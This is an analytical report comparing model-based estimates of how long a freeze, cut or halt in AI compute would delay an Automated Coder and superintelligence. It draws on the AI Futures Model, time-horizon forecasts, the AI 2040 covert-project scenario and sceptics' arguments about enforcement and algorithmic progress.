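In early 2026 a team member ran the model with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, and stopped the growth of both experiment and training compute at different dates.

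| When compute growth stops | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't stop | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Without a freeze, superintelligence would arrive in 2031. Stopping compute growth in 2029 would delay it by about four years, to about 2035, and stopping it in 2027 would delay it by at least thirteen years, to 2044 or later.

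The team member also worked through a simplified version by hand, which makes it easier to see where the slowdown comes from:

1. Ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. The project based this figure on interviews and surveys.
2. A hundred times as many human programmers would roughly double research effort. The calculation raises this to a threefold gain to allow for other research staff.
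3. Without a freeze, experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year and staff 1.5- to twofold. Compute then raises research effort by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.55 each year, and staff by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.2.
4. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research effort. A freeze leaves the other 30%.
5. The growth rate of efficiency drifts down towards 30% of what it would have been. Over the first twelve years of a freeze that starts in 2027, it averages about half.
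6. Growth in training compute also stops. The calculation treats it as contributing about as much to progress as efficiency does, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its former speed.

Someone in the same discussion had already guessed a quarter without using the model, reasoning that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growing hardware. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives this guess some support, since it attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to innovations that save more compute in larger training runs.

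The 2.5-fold figure matters most in this calculation, and it is a judgement. Other modellers use similar values. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so ten times the compute gives 3.2 times the pace. A survey behind *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same forecasters, implies about 2.7. Most of these values seem to rest on researchers' opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be.

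Companies now use compute freely to get results sooner. Under a freeze, their researchers would probably choose experiments more carefully, which would make the slowdown smaller. But some discoveries may come only from studying models larger than any that exist, in which case a freeze would slow research more than estimated in the surveys.

### Why the start date matters so much

A freeze stops a company from getting more compute for experiments, but the company keeps what it already has. Research effort does not drop, and efficiency improves at nearly the old rate until the lack of additional compute begins to slow it. A company that is close to its goal can reach it before then.

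To see from the equation how large this effect can be, suppose that efficiency is growing threefold a year when compute freezes, and that β is 0.4, chosen only for illustration.

| Efficiency still needed | Time if compute keeps growing | Time if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1 year | 1.3 years |
| 9× | 2 years | 3.2 years |
| 27× | 3 years | 6.2 years |
| 243× | 5 years | 18.2 years |

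A freeze delays a company one year from its goal by about three months, and a company five years away by thirteen years. Training compute, which these figures leave out, stops growing immediately, so even the 2029 freeze lengthens the wait for an Automated Coder from about 1.2 years to 2.2.

The dates in the model's default forecast therefore matter as much as the details of the freeze, and they have since moved earlier. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that his colleague Eli Lifland's had moved by a similar amount. A freeze at the start of 2027 would then begin a year and a half before the milestone, roughly as close to it as the 2029 freeze was in the original run. If the ratios from that run carried over, the Automated Coder would arrive around the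 end of 2029 and superintelligence around the end of 2033, a delay of about four years. This is a rough estimate from the published numbers, but the thirteen-year delay no longer fits the forecasters' own dates.

The same freeze would cause a much longer delay under a forecast of slower progress. Kokotajlo's settings assume that AI's ability to do long tasks grows faster than exponentially. With plain exponential growth, his Automated Coder arrives in 2035, although he puts little weight on that result. A freeze in 2027 would then remove eight years of compute growth before that date.

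### A forecast based on how long AI can work alone

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. It forecasts the "time horizon", a measure from the evaluation group METR. An AI has a one-hour time horizon at 50% reliability if it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months while compute also grew exponentially.

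The model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective compute. It also assumes that efficiency follows the research equation above, with experiment compute as the only input. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Because training compute grows along with experiment compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of total research compute. If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too.

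The three tested one part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because each family includes models of several sizes, trained with similar methods but different amounts of compute. They measured or estimated each model's time horizon and plotted it against training compute on logarithmic scales. One slope fitted both families reasonably well across about four orders of magnitude. It explained 91% of the variation within each family, or 95% after they corrected for the larger Llama models having too little training data for their size. On this slope, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

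They do not call the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and the gains seem to level off for the largest models. The test also deliberately holds training methods fixed. It therefore supports the claim that more compute makes a better model, but gives no evidence for the claim that matters for a halt, which is that less experiment compute slows the discovery of better methods.

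For their forecast, they used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and then held growth at its 2029–2030 rate. AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 if the trend simply continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If extra compute also brings shrinking gains, as the levelling off suggests, the delays get longer, and AI that can do one-week tasks with 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

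OpenAI's compute keeps growing in this forecast, so the seven years apply to a slowdown, not a freeze. The paper's appendix allows a rough calculation for a freeze. It adds human researchers as a second input and estimates that halving compute growth would reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45%, because the company's staff would still grow 1.6-fold a year. The relationship is linear, so stopping compute growth would reduce time horizon growth by about 90%. Time horizons would then double every five or six years instead of every seven months.

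Progress would eventually settle at that rate. The paper's approximation works well only while compute grows quickly, and after a complete freeze progress could take many years to slow that much. In the AI Futures calculation, progress averages a quarter of its former speed over the first twelve years, but the implied long-run figure is similar to the paper's, at about 15%. The two calculations therefore differ less than their headline numbers do.

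### If AI does the research

The time-horizon model deliberately rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve the methods for training AI, the improved AI works faster still, and progress keeps accelerating on existing chips. In the model, only experiment compute drives research, so more or better researchers make no difference. Whitfill and his co-authors say the model is accurate only until such a singularity begins, if one is possible.

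It is unclear whether frozen compute would prevent an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in one version of its analysis that extra research labour can readily replace compute. In another version, which allows for experiments that need more compute as frontier models grow, it finds that labour can hardly replace compute at all. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed because nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way.

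The AI Futures Model takes a middle position. In the model, AI coders speed up research, but without more compute even an unlimited number of them could multiply research effort at most fifteenfold. The freezes in the table above therefore also slow progress after the Automated Coder arrives, by a factor of three or four.

Gan assumes the opposite. In his model, research on the same amount of compute becomes ten times as productive between the point where AI automates machine learning engineering and the point where it surpasses top human experts in every field. Progress would speed up during that period even if compute stayed constant. A freeze would still remove the extra acceleration from adding chips, but if Gan's assumption is right, a freeze that begins late would achieve much less.

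### Cutting compute as well as freezing it

A halt that shut down most of AI companies' chips, or moved them elsewhere, would reduce research compute instead of only stopping its growth. A 2026 analysis using a modified AI Futures Model compares a company that loses nine-tenths of its compute at a given milestone with one whose compute and staff stay constant. The first company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

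The modellers had to change how the model counts effective compute. The usual method multiplies all the compute a company has ever used for training by its current efficiency. This works reasonably well when compute changes smoothly, but poorly after a sudden cut. If the modeller cuts the accumulated total tenfold, the company's AI immediately becomes worse, although the company still has its best AI system. If the modeller leaves the total alone, every new method makes all past training more effective, and the cut appears to have little effect. In the modified model, a better method makes only later training more effective.

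Two relationships then determine the slowdown. Let N be the factor by which progress slows. Let s be the software efficiency of the company with a tenth of the compute, divided by the other company's efficiency when it had the same capability. The company with less compute needs better software to reach that capability, so s is greater than 1.

- Its training adds effective compute more slowly, by a factor of N = 10 / s.
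- Its software improves more slowly, by a factor of N = 10^λ × s^β. It has less compute for experiments, and it has already found more of the easy ideas.

After an initial period of adjustment, both have to hold, which gives

N = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β))

If ten times the compute gives 2.5 times the research effort, λ is about 0.4. The slowdown is then 3.7-fold for a β of 0.4, 5-fold for a β of 1 and 6.3-fold for a β of 2. It approaches tenfold when ideas get harder to find very quickly (a very high β). Most of the uncertainty in the published interval comes from the current rate of software progress and from the effect of experiment compute, which the project again estimated by polling AI researchers.

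The estimated slowdown changes little with the capability level at which the cut happens, though it falls to about fivefold if the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder. The model treats AI development as one continuous training run, but real companies sometimes have to restart training from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the compute. The modellers therefore think a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more.

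A cut in compute would slow progress more once AI systems do most of the research, because those systems run on the same chips. Another analyst's rough guess is that a fivefold cut would make algorithmic progress about two times slower with today's human staff, but 3.5 times slower after full automation.

The sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute is in addition to the slowdown from a freeze. If a freeze in 2029 stretches the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence to four years, a tenfold cut would stretch it to about 24 years, or between 14 and 32 using the published interval. Multiplying the results is crude, since the two calculations freeze compute at different times and treat staff differently. A separate calculation with the project's software framework assumed a 90% cut in the leading lab's present and future compute, together with an attack on the AI supply chain.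 It found a delay of about 7.5 years, or six months if the cut came just before superintelligence would have finished training. The 24-year figure deserves little weight because the two methods give such different results.

### From a freeze to a halt

These models simulate the leading AI company, which keeps working openly with its staff and methods. None of them includes moving chips into monitored sites, banning research or capping the size of training runs. They therefore estimate delay, not how long a halt could hold against someone secretly evading it.

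A rule that stopped the production of new chips would also be weaker than the freeze in the models, which stops the growth of compute for research. AI companies use many of their chips to serve customers and could move those chips to research. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years by using a larger share of their chips for training, even if their total compute grew more slowly. Research would slow only after companies had no more chips to move, and judging by runs of the AI Futures Model, a year or two could matter a great deal.

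Compute growth may also slow without any agreement. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using its results, because companies have to build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. On that estimate, a trillion-dollar cluster arrives around 2035 instead of 2030. The AI Futures calculation already includes some slowing. If growth slowed more than it assumes, AI would arrive later even without a freeze, and the freeze would account for less of the total delay.

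A treaty like MIRI's would restrict companies that obeyed it more than a freeze would, since it would ban both large training runs and the research itself. A hidden project would ignore those rules, but it would have fewer chips for its experiments. If it started with the same methods as a leading company and a tenth of the research compute, the sixfold figure would be a reasonable first guess at how much slower its progress would be than that company's under a freeze. The comparison assumes the project could recruit equally good researchers, which would be difficult in secret. The AI Futures Project has modelled the hidden-project case separately, for a deal between the United States and China.

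## The AI 2040 estimate for a secret project under a US–China deal

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes year by year what they think governments should do about AI. One of its supplements covers a secret Chinese project that tries to build superintelligence while the United States and China have a deal to slow down AI development. In the scenario, such a project succeeds in about 2044, fourteen years after the deal takes full effect.

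### What the deal allows

The AI 2040 scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write it, the American government makes only good choices in the scenario, while other governments follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. In the late 2020s the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to get ready.

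The deal starts with a complete but temporary stop. AI companies resume larger training runs in January 2030, once both governments are confident that nobody can steal model weights. The governments then raise a shared ceiling on capability until the mid-2030s, stopping at the level of the best human experts. They use AI at that level for safety research for several years, and superintelligence follows in 2040.

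Under the plan, companies have to publish their methods but keep their weights private. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also aims to spread power across more companies and countries. Governments regulate research on better methods and steer companies towards improving their models mainly through larger training runs, because a hidden project can copy a published method but cannot copy the chips those runs need.

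AI 2040 also expects publication to weaken the incentive to look for better methods, because no company could keep a discovery to itself. Critics replied that researchers like to publish, and that companies would still gain from being first. On a podcast, Dean accepted the point about researchers and conceded that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

### The project's chips

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and AI companies use roughly half of them for research. The secret project has about 500,000. That is 0.25% of the world's stock, or one for every 200 that AI companies use for research.

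The team's median estimate of how many chips China could divert is 1.5 million, three times the number in the scenario, though a team member noted that it doesn't allow for the chance of detection. A passage that one reader quoted from the supplement gives an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million chips with 200 million in the world. The interval assumes that China begins a year before the deal, that both sides act competently and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation.

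Astral Codex Ten gives a third figure, 1.5%, and says a project of that size would need more than a decade. The post describes the 1.5% both as a share of all existing chips, which would mean 3 million chips, and as a share of China's own, which would mean 500,000 if China owned about a sixth of the world's stock. The 500,000 figure would agree with the scenario.

According to a reader who worked through the scenario's branch about the secret project, expert-level AI arrives in 2043 and superintelligence a year later. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that the project both stays hidden and advances fast enough, and concludes that China would have no reason to try.

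### Why the project takes fourteen years

The same reader asked why the project needs more than ten years for what looked like one year of work. In the branch where the two countries race, superintelligence arrives in 2031, a year after the deal takes effect. The team answered that compute is a key driver of progress and that the project has far less of it than a normal AI company. In their short answer, they didn't mention the project's staff or the difficulty of working in secret, which would both probably slow it further.

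The AI Futures Model's sixfold figure allows a rough check of this answer. If a project with a tenth of the research compute takes six times as long, one that takes fourteen times as long has a thirtieth of the compute. A leading company would then have 15 million research chips, or 15% of the scenario's total, which seems plausible.

The reader may have underestimated the remaining work. In a reply under *Additional research for Plan A*, a team member wrote that the deal begins about a year before the Automated Coder milestone. Kokotajlo's settings in the AI Futures Model put superintelligence 1.33 years after that milestone. With 2.3 years of work left, fourteen years is a sixfold slowdown, and the leading company would have 5 million research chips. On either estimate of the remaining work, the shortage of chips is enough to explain the fourteen years.

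The next table shows how the estimate changes with the number of chips. It starts from fourteen years for 500,000 chips and applies the sixfold rule to other sizes. The last column uses the rule's published 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The table simplifies the team's model, and its results are only rough.

| Hidden chips | What the number represents | Years to superintelligence | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
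| 50,000 | A tenth of the scenario's project | 84 | 49–112 |
| 200,000 | Low end of the diversion estimate | 29 | 23–32 |
| 500,000 | The scenario's project | 14 | (fixed) |
| 1.5 million | Median diversion estimate | 6 | 5–8 |
| 2.8 million | High end of the diversion estimate | 4 | 3–5 |
| 5 million | Ten times the scenario's project | 2 | 2–4 |

The number of chips matters more than the uncertainty in the rule. A project with the median 1.5 million chips would finish around 2036, four years before the scenario's legal developers build superintelligence. If the rule is roughly right, the deal would depend on finding such a project, because the shortage of chips would not delay it long enough.

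The rule probably exaggerates the differences, especially for the smallest project. Every project can use published methods, so a small one would not have to discover everything itself. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* follow-up post, which lists questions for further research, calls the relationship between compute and speed central to judging any control on chips. It also says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

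The estimate also depends heavily on when the deal starts. On the first reading, each month of ordinary progress before the deal saves the hidden project fourteen months, and on the second it saves six. The team member wrote that covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began when the Automated Coder arrived or later, and less worrying if it began well before the scenario's date. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was mid-2028. On that forecast, governments would have to start the deal around mid-2027 to keep the scenario's one-year margin before the Automated Coder.

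### What the project learns from open research

The fourteen-year estimate also implies a rate of improvement in training methods. If the leading company has thirty times the project's chips and would have tripled its training efficiency in its remaining year of work, the project needs a 90-fold gain in efficiency, which takes fourteen years at about 38% a year. If AI sped up research enough for the company to achieve a 729-fold gain in that year, as in one of Forethought's simulated outcomes, the project would have to double its efficiency every year to finish in the same time.

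The low figure is close to the 50% a year that Rahman assumed for a research ban. *AI 2040* has no such ban. The slow progress comes from the project's lack of chips and from government limits on research elsewhere, and those limits are less secure than the chip shortage.

A participant in the discussion doubted that regulators could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two. He imagined a small American agency receiving complaints about bias, persuasion and the effect of data centres on fish while companies copied a new technique that nobody had fully disclosed. If published methods improved at half the historical speed, or 1.73-fold a year, the 90-fold gain would take about eight years and the project would finish in 2038, two years before superintelligence arrives in the scenario.

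According to AI 2040, some kinds of progress spread more easily than others. New model designs and better optimisation methods are easy to copy, but huge libraries of training tasks and methods that work only on very large runs are not. The team would like to find ways to encourage these large-scale methods, since they would help legal companies and be useless to a small hidden project. MIT FutureTech found that most past gains in pre-training came from scale-dependent innovations, which gives the idea some support, but nobody has shown that governments could steer research in this way.

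A more efficient kind of AI would defeat the approach. One reader argued that the human brain may need only about one petaFLOP per second (10^15 operations per second), which a single H100 can supply. By that comparison, a project with 1.5 million chips has enough hardware for more than a million brains and lacks only the right method. The team replied that this favours their plan, since it is better for legal progress to come from chips, which do not spread to covert projects as methods do. The reader then asked what would stop a secret project from finding the restricted methods itself. The sixfold rule would help, since experiments need chips too, but it would not prevent researchers from developing a new approach that takes few experiments.

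### Objections to the deal

In another objection, the reader argued that the United States would use up its whole lead, because if the deal froze AI at today's level, China could still catch up to that level, and with all research public nobody could gain a new lead. The team disagreed because by 2040, in the scenario, lie detectors and privacy-preserving inspection of data centres have made both governments very confident that no covert project exists. The team also thought inspectors would very likely find a project of this size without such tools, though it was less certain of this.

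This reply addresses hidden rivals but does little to answer worries about open ones. It also relies on inventions that may not arrive. In the same discussion, a team member estimated about a two-thirds chance of getting the kind of lie detectors described if AI pauses at the level of top human experts, and said the plan did not depend on them. But the reply about covert projects depends on them more than the team member implied.

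A related worry is that the deal might collapse. The reader argued that Anthropic might build superintelligence if there were no deal, but that dozens of laboratories around the world might do so after a collapse. Tom Davidson calls the problem "dry tinder". In the scenario, the world keeps adding chips that the deal keeps away from AI research, and companies could redirect them quickly if the deal failed. The plan relies partly on deterrence, with each side able to destroy the other's data centres. Destroying them would remove chips after a breakdown, but every laboratory would still know the published methods. The AI Futures Project suggests that a version of the plan could limit compute instead of methods, which would leave less tinder and might be easier to enforce.

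China might also run a secret project without expecting it to succeed. A reader of the AI 2040 blog argued that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project failed. This is a fair criticism of the conclusion that a chance of success below 10% makes cheating pointless. That conclusion would hold only if the harm to China from being discovered outweighed the value of a small chance of success, which AI 2040 would have to show.

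One objection is that chips wear out, which would make the estimate longer. A participant thought that most would fail after about five years of use. If 10% failed each year, a project with 500,000 chips would have about 115,000 left after fourteen years. Without replacements, the project might never finish, and even with a few it would be slower than in the scenario.

### How much applies to a full halt

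Under a full halt, as in MIRI's draft, the secret project would start with the same hidden chips and face the same shortage. If the research ban worked, the project would have no newly published methods to copy. It would also have no better models to steal or to learn from by training on their answers. The AI Futures Project counts both theft and training on another model's answers among its open problems. A ban that only partly worked would leave the project with some of these advantages.

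Other differences would make a halt more fragile. The lie detectors in the scenario come from AI-assisted research, which a halt would forbid, so inspectors would have to rely on ordinary methods for much longer. A halt might also have to last for decades, while the deal has to hold only until 2040.

A secret project would also gain more from success under a halt than under the deal. In *AI 2040*, legal companies reach expert-level AI around 2035, so a secret project that gets there in 2043 is eight years late. Under a halt, nobody else would be advancing, so the same project would have the most capable AI in the world. For this reason, a team member thought a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain an advantage under a halt, though it would gain little under the deal. He imagined it making "an OOM or two" (one or two orders of magnitude) of progress in methods between 2030 and 2040,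 then needing a few more years to automate AI research and a few more to reach superintelligence.

That progress works out at 26% to 58% a year. He offered it as an illustration and said it wasn't obvious how such a case would go. But it suggests that the team would expect a 100,000-chip project to finish in the 2040s, whereas the sixfold rule, applied to a fifth of the scenario's chips, would give almost fifty years. The rule is therefore probably too steep for small projects, and the 84 years in the table is probably too long.

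Participants in the discussion also gave figures for other policies closer to a halt. One wanted governments to dismantle the chip supply chain, and expected that if the agreement later failed, rebuilding the chain and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. A team member called this a variant of the indefinite halt that the scenario offers as an alternative. Someone at Lightcone, whose staff worked on the scenario, preferred to restrict the supply of chips heavily and let research continue more slowly, and guessed that in many cases this would buy 15 to 30 years by itself. A team member called this one of about five plans that could compete with their own. Neither participant gave a calculation for their estimate.

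## The view that a halt would buy only a few years

Many people who follow AI closely doubt that controlling chips could hold back dangerous systems for long. They expect training methods to improve until a dangerous training run needs too little hardware for any authority to police, and some think the world already has enough chips for one. Few of them say how many years a halt would delay such systems. Some of their arguments concern the downsides of a halt rather than how long it could last.

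### From a data centre to a single machine

In March 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders said he would propose a ban on building new AI data centres. The AI Futures Project's team member reported the results for frozen compute in the online discussion that followed. A commenter there argued that one machine will eventually be able to do the training that now takes a data centre, though it would take somewhat longer. By then, the commenter argued, even limiting everyone to a single chip would not stop dangerous training. Governments would have to destroy every chip large enough to run the finished AI, which the commenter did not expect them to do.

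A commenter in the discussion estimated that if the world stopped making CPUs (ordinary computer processors) and GPUs (the chips AI runs on), AI timelines would lengthen by a factor of 1.3 to 3, and by no more than a few years. The chips already in place could probably produce AI that is overwhelmingly superhuman, though with strange gaps in its abilities.

This is an estimate of delay, so it depends on how soon superintelligence would arrive without a halt.

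| Wait without a halt | Wait if stretched 1.3 times | Wait if stretched 3 times | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.6 years | 6 years | 0.6 to 4 years |
| 5 years | 6.5 years | 15 years | 1.5 to 10 years |
| 10 years | 13 years | 30 years | 3 to 20 years |

The whole range of the estimate amounts to "a few years" only if one expects superintelligence within about two years. Kokotajlo's settings in the AI Futures Model put superintelligence in 2031, and with that date the upper end of the range is a delay of about ten years. The view that a halt would buy only a few years comes as much from expecting superintelligence soon as from doubting that chips matter.

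The commenter gave no calculation for this range. If half of AI progress comes from growth in training compute, as the AI Futures calculation assumes, then ending that growth without slowing research would double the wait. A factor of 1.3 implies that compute growth supplies less than a quarter of progress. A factor of 3 implies that research on methods also slows, by about a third if the half-and-half assumption is right. The model's runs gave a factor of just under 2 for a freeze in 2029 and about 4 for one in 2027, so the sceptic and the modellers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

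Another participant replied that finding a method that needs little computing power is much harder than copying one. They argued that people who had the recipe for superintelligence and ten years to study it would find a way to run it in a single data centre, but would struggle to discover the recipe with only that much computing power. The commenter thought that today's models lack some part of intelligence, and that researchers can only look for it by training ever larger models and analysing how they learn. The commenter admitted that their expectations about when advanced AI will arrive are unusual.

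The distinction is sound, but it gives less reason to expect a halt to last if the halt begins when AI is already close to being dangerous. If developers stop one step short, they have already found most of the methods needed, and a hidden project has little left to do except reduce the computing power those methods require.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) proposes a hard cap on all the compute a company uses for research and development, with a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap and a separate cap on individual training runs as a backstop. The aim is to slow the discovery of better methods, which a cap on training runs alone does not do. The scheme would work only on companies that report their compute, so it would slow a secret project mainly by leaving it fewer new methods to copy.

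### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

Carlsmith gives the most careful version of this view in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He works at Anthropic but writes for himself, and he supports building the capacity to restrain AI. He starts from an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue actor with a tenth of the leader's compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

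If the leader stopped well short of dangerous AI, a rogue actor would have to surpass it to end the halt, which would take longer. The figures also assume that methods improve at their usual speed whatever happens to the researchers and their chips. If methods improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumed for a research ban, the same two actors would need 5.7 and 11.4 years.

That assumption accounts for most of the difference between Carlsmith's figures and those in *AI 2040*. On one reading, the scenario's secret project needs a 90-fold gain in efficiency and takes fourteen years. If the compute required halved every eight months, the same gain would take a little over four years. The AI Futures Project expects a project with few chips to discover methods slowly, and Carlsmith's simple calculation doesn't account for this.

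Carlsmith expects a pause to slow research, though he notes that AI systems doing the research could speed it up. He concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, "and potentially for decently longer". He calls the difficulty of restricting research a serious and possibly fatal barrier to pauses lasting decades.

He also describes how an agreement's own terms could shorten the time it holds. If it allows some development to continue after a safety review, the reviewers need to see a country's most sensitive methods. Some reviewers would come from rival countries and might pass the methods to a secret programme at home. A complete stop avoids this problem but gives up the safety research on new systems that Carlsmith wants a pause to allow.

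### Enforcement that has to tighten every year

By the MIRI team's arithmetic, a monitoring limit of sixteen chips would have to fall below one chip within three years if efficiency kept tripling each year. Matthew Barnett's essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) is an early and full statement of where this leads. He is not the Barnett who works at MIRI.

Matthew Barnett argues, from an estimate of the brain's computing speed, that training human-level AI should eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. He reasons that even if an international ban made hardware 1,000% more expensive, about a decade of ordinary progress would bring the cost back down. Better methods come mostly from small experiments and public papers, so stopping their development would take worldwide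 monitoring and police to suppress what people normally regard as free speech.

Countries would also have a strong reason to cheat. Governments have repeatedly tried and failed to eliminate tax havens, because a country gains by becoming one. Matthew Barnett expects the gains from advanced AI to be much larger. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain. As an illustration, he quotes a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones that uploads everything it records for inspection.

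The estimate of a decade assumes that the chip industry continues as before. If the computing speed that a dollar buys grew by only 6% a year, as in the slow case used earlier, it would take about 41 years to offset an elevenfold price rise. A halt that controlled the chip factories would therefore remove much of the pressure from cheaper hardware, but the harder problem of methods would remain.

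In the essay, Matthew Barnett objects to what a long halt would require and does not really argue that a halt would be short. He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He pointed out that Germany's three-month halt on nuclear power in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. He also expected governments to be afraid of lifting a long pause, because developers would suddenly put all the accumulated chips to use. His range is wide and has no calculation behind it, but it shows that he thought a long halt was quite possible.

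A commenter in a different online exchange gave a shorter timetable. If governments stopped large training runs and new data centres at once, the commenter expected that within ten years a system capable of improving itself would come within reach of small private data centres, then home servers, then ordinary personal computers. A ban would then have to include these measures:

- confiscating personal computers above a certain power
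- closing every data centre that a government did not control
- stopping public sales of parts that people could assemble into clusters
- blocking encrypted internet traffic, so that people could not train a model together across many machines
- inspecting every other government's facilities, including secret military ones

The commenter did not believe that governments would do this, however frightened they were.

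The ten-year estimate assumes that the compute a given budget can buy goes 3.2 times as far each year, the rate needed to cut a training run from 100,000 H100s to one in that time. This is roughly the historical trend continuing as though there were no halt. At the combined slow rate of 1.64-fold a year, the same reduction would take about 23 years.

Inspectors looking for hidden sites would soon have to search many more places if efficiency kept improving at its historical rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than ten megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s need. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, enough for 100 H100s. If efficiency tripled each year, 100 H100s could do the work of 10,000 after a little over four years, and inspectors would have to cover the larger group. That group still leaves out sites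 that nobody has labelled as data centres, and 100 H100s fit into a twelve-metre container with ordinary commercial cooling.

However, Koopmanschap and Barten also find that watching the chips at known sites and tracking new chips from the factory would become more expensive but remain possible. If the tracking works, inspectors only have to find the chips that already existed when the agreement began. *AI Breakout Time* adds that a single advanced lithography machine costs about $400 million, and that authorities can trace sales of that size much more easily than $40,000 ones. Enforcement would therefore not have to reach into people's homes as long as ordinary computers are too weak to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze consumer chips, so the argument about personal computers remains open.

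One reader of Matthew Barnett's essay was puzzled by its suggestion that a long halt would require a police state. If humans were still around in 2230 and AI had hardly advanced since 2030, the reader's first guess would be that strong norms against building it and treaties on specialised hardware had been enough. This would also require better ways to tell dangerous computing from harmless computing. That view is reasonable if dangerous AI keeps needing unusual hardware, but Barnett argues that it won't.

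### Chips and models that already exist

A ban on new data centres leaves the existing ones running. A commenter on *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* (2026) thought compute was the main thing missing, because "we already have the algorithms". The exception was continual learning, an AI's ability to keep learning after its training ends, and researchers could work on that during a pause.

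Existing models can also become more useful without further training. Another writer on the proposal lists software that lets a model act as an agent, instruction files that describe how to do a task, and programs that check a model's answers. Human-written instruction files raised agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points in early tests. If a model succeeds half the time and a program can reliably recognise a correct answer, two attempts raise the success rate to 75%. These tools are text files and a few hundred lines of code, so inspectors could not find them by looking for chips.

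The same writer thinks these gains may level off at two or three times a model's present capability. Repeated attempts help only with tasks the model sometimes gets right, which is a reason to doubt that they alone would turn a safe model into a dangerous one. They could still make models more useful to researchers in a hidden project.

This objection is strongest against a ban on construction or chip production. It is weaker against MIRI's proposal, which also covers existing chips, so only the chips that governments fail to find would matter.

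One commenter thought a pause beginning two or three years before AI could take over would probably do good, but one beginning only six to twelve months before might do harm. By then, AI might need only ten times more compute or one better method to take over, and the pause would probably cover only giant training runs. If efficiency triples annually, a tenfold gap in compute closes in 2.1 years.

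Some supporters of a ban reply that it would discourage people as well as limit their chips, because researchers, investors and other governments would see building advanced AI as illegitimate if it were against the law. One commenter expected a ban to drive away more money and talent than an ordinary failed research programme would. This seems likely for companies and universities, which have to recruit and raise money openly, though nobody has measured it.

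This argument is less convincing for governments. Within a year of the United States tightening its controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (2026). A rival imposed those controls on China, and a government that had joined an agreement voluntarily might behave differently. But a commentary from the National University of Singapore quotes Anthropic's warning that the "incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since whoever continues while others pause could take the lead.

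### Too short or too costly

Some well-known objections to a pause don't depend on how long it could last. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) thinks governments are unlikely ever to establish a global pause that does what its advocates want. She also thinks a successful one would do more harm than good, because the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. This second objection is compatible with a halt that holds for fifty years.

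In *Press Play To Continue* (2026), Leicht calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics". He writes that a ban on building data centres would crash the AI market and pause the progress it drives. He therefore assumes that such a ban would work, at least at first, which the commenter who expected a factor of 1.3 would dispute.

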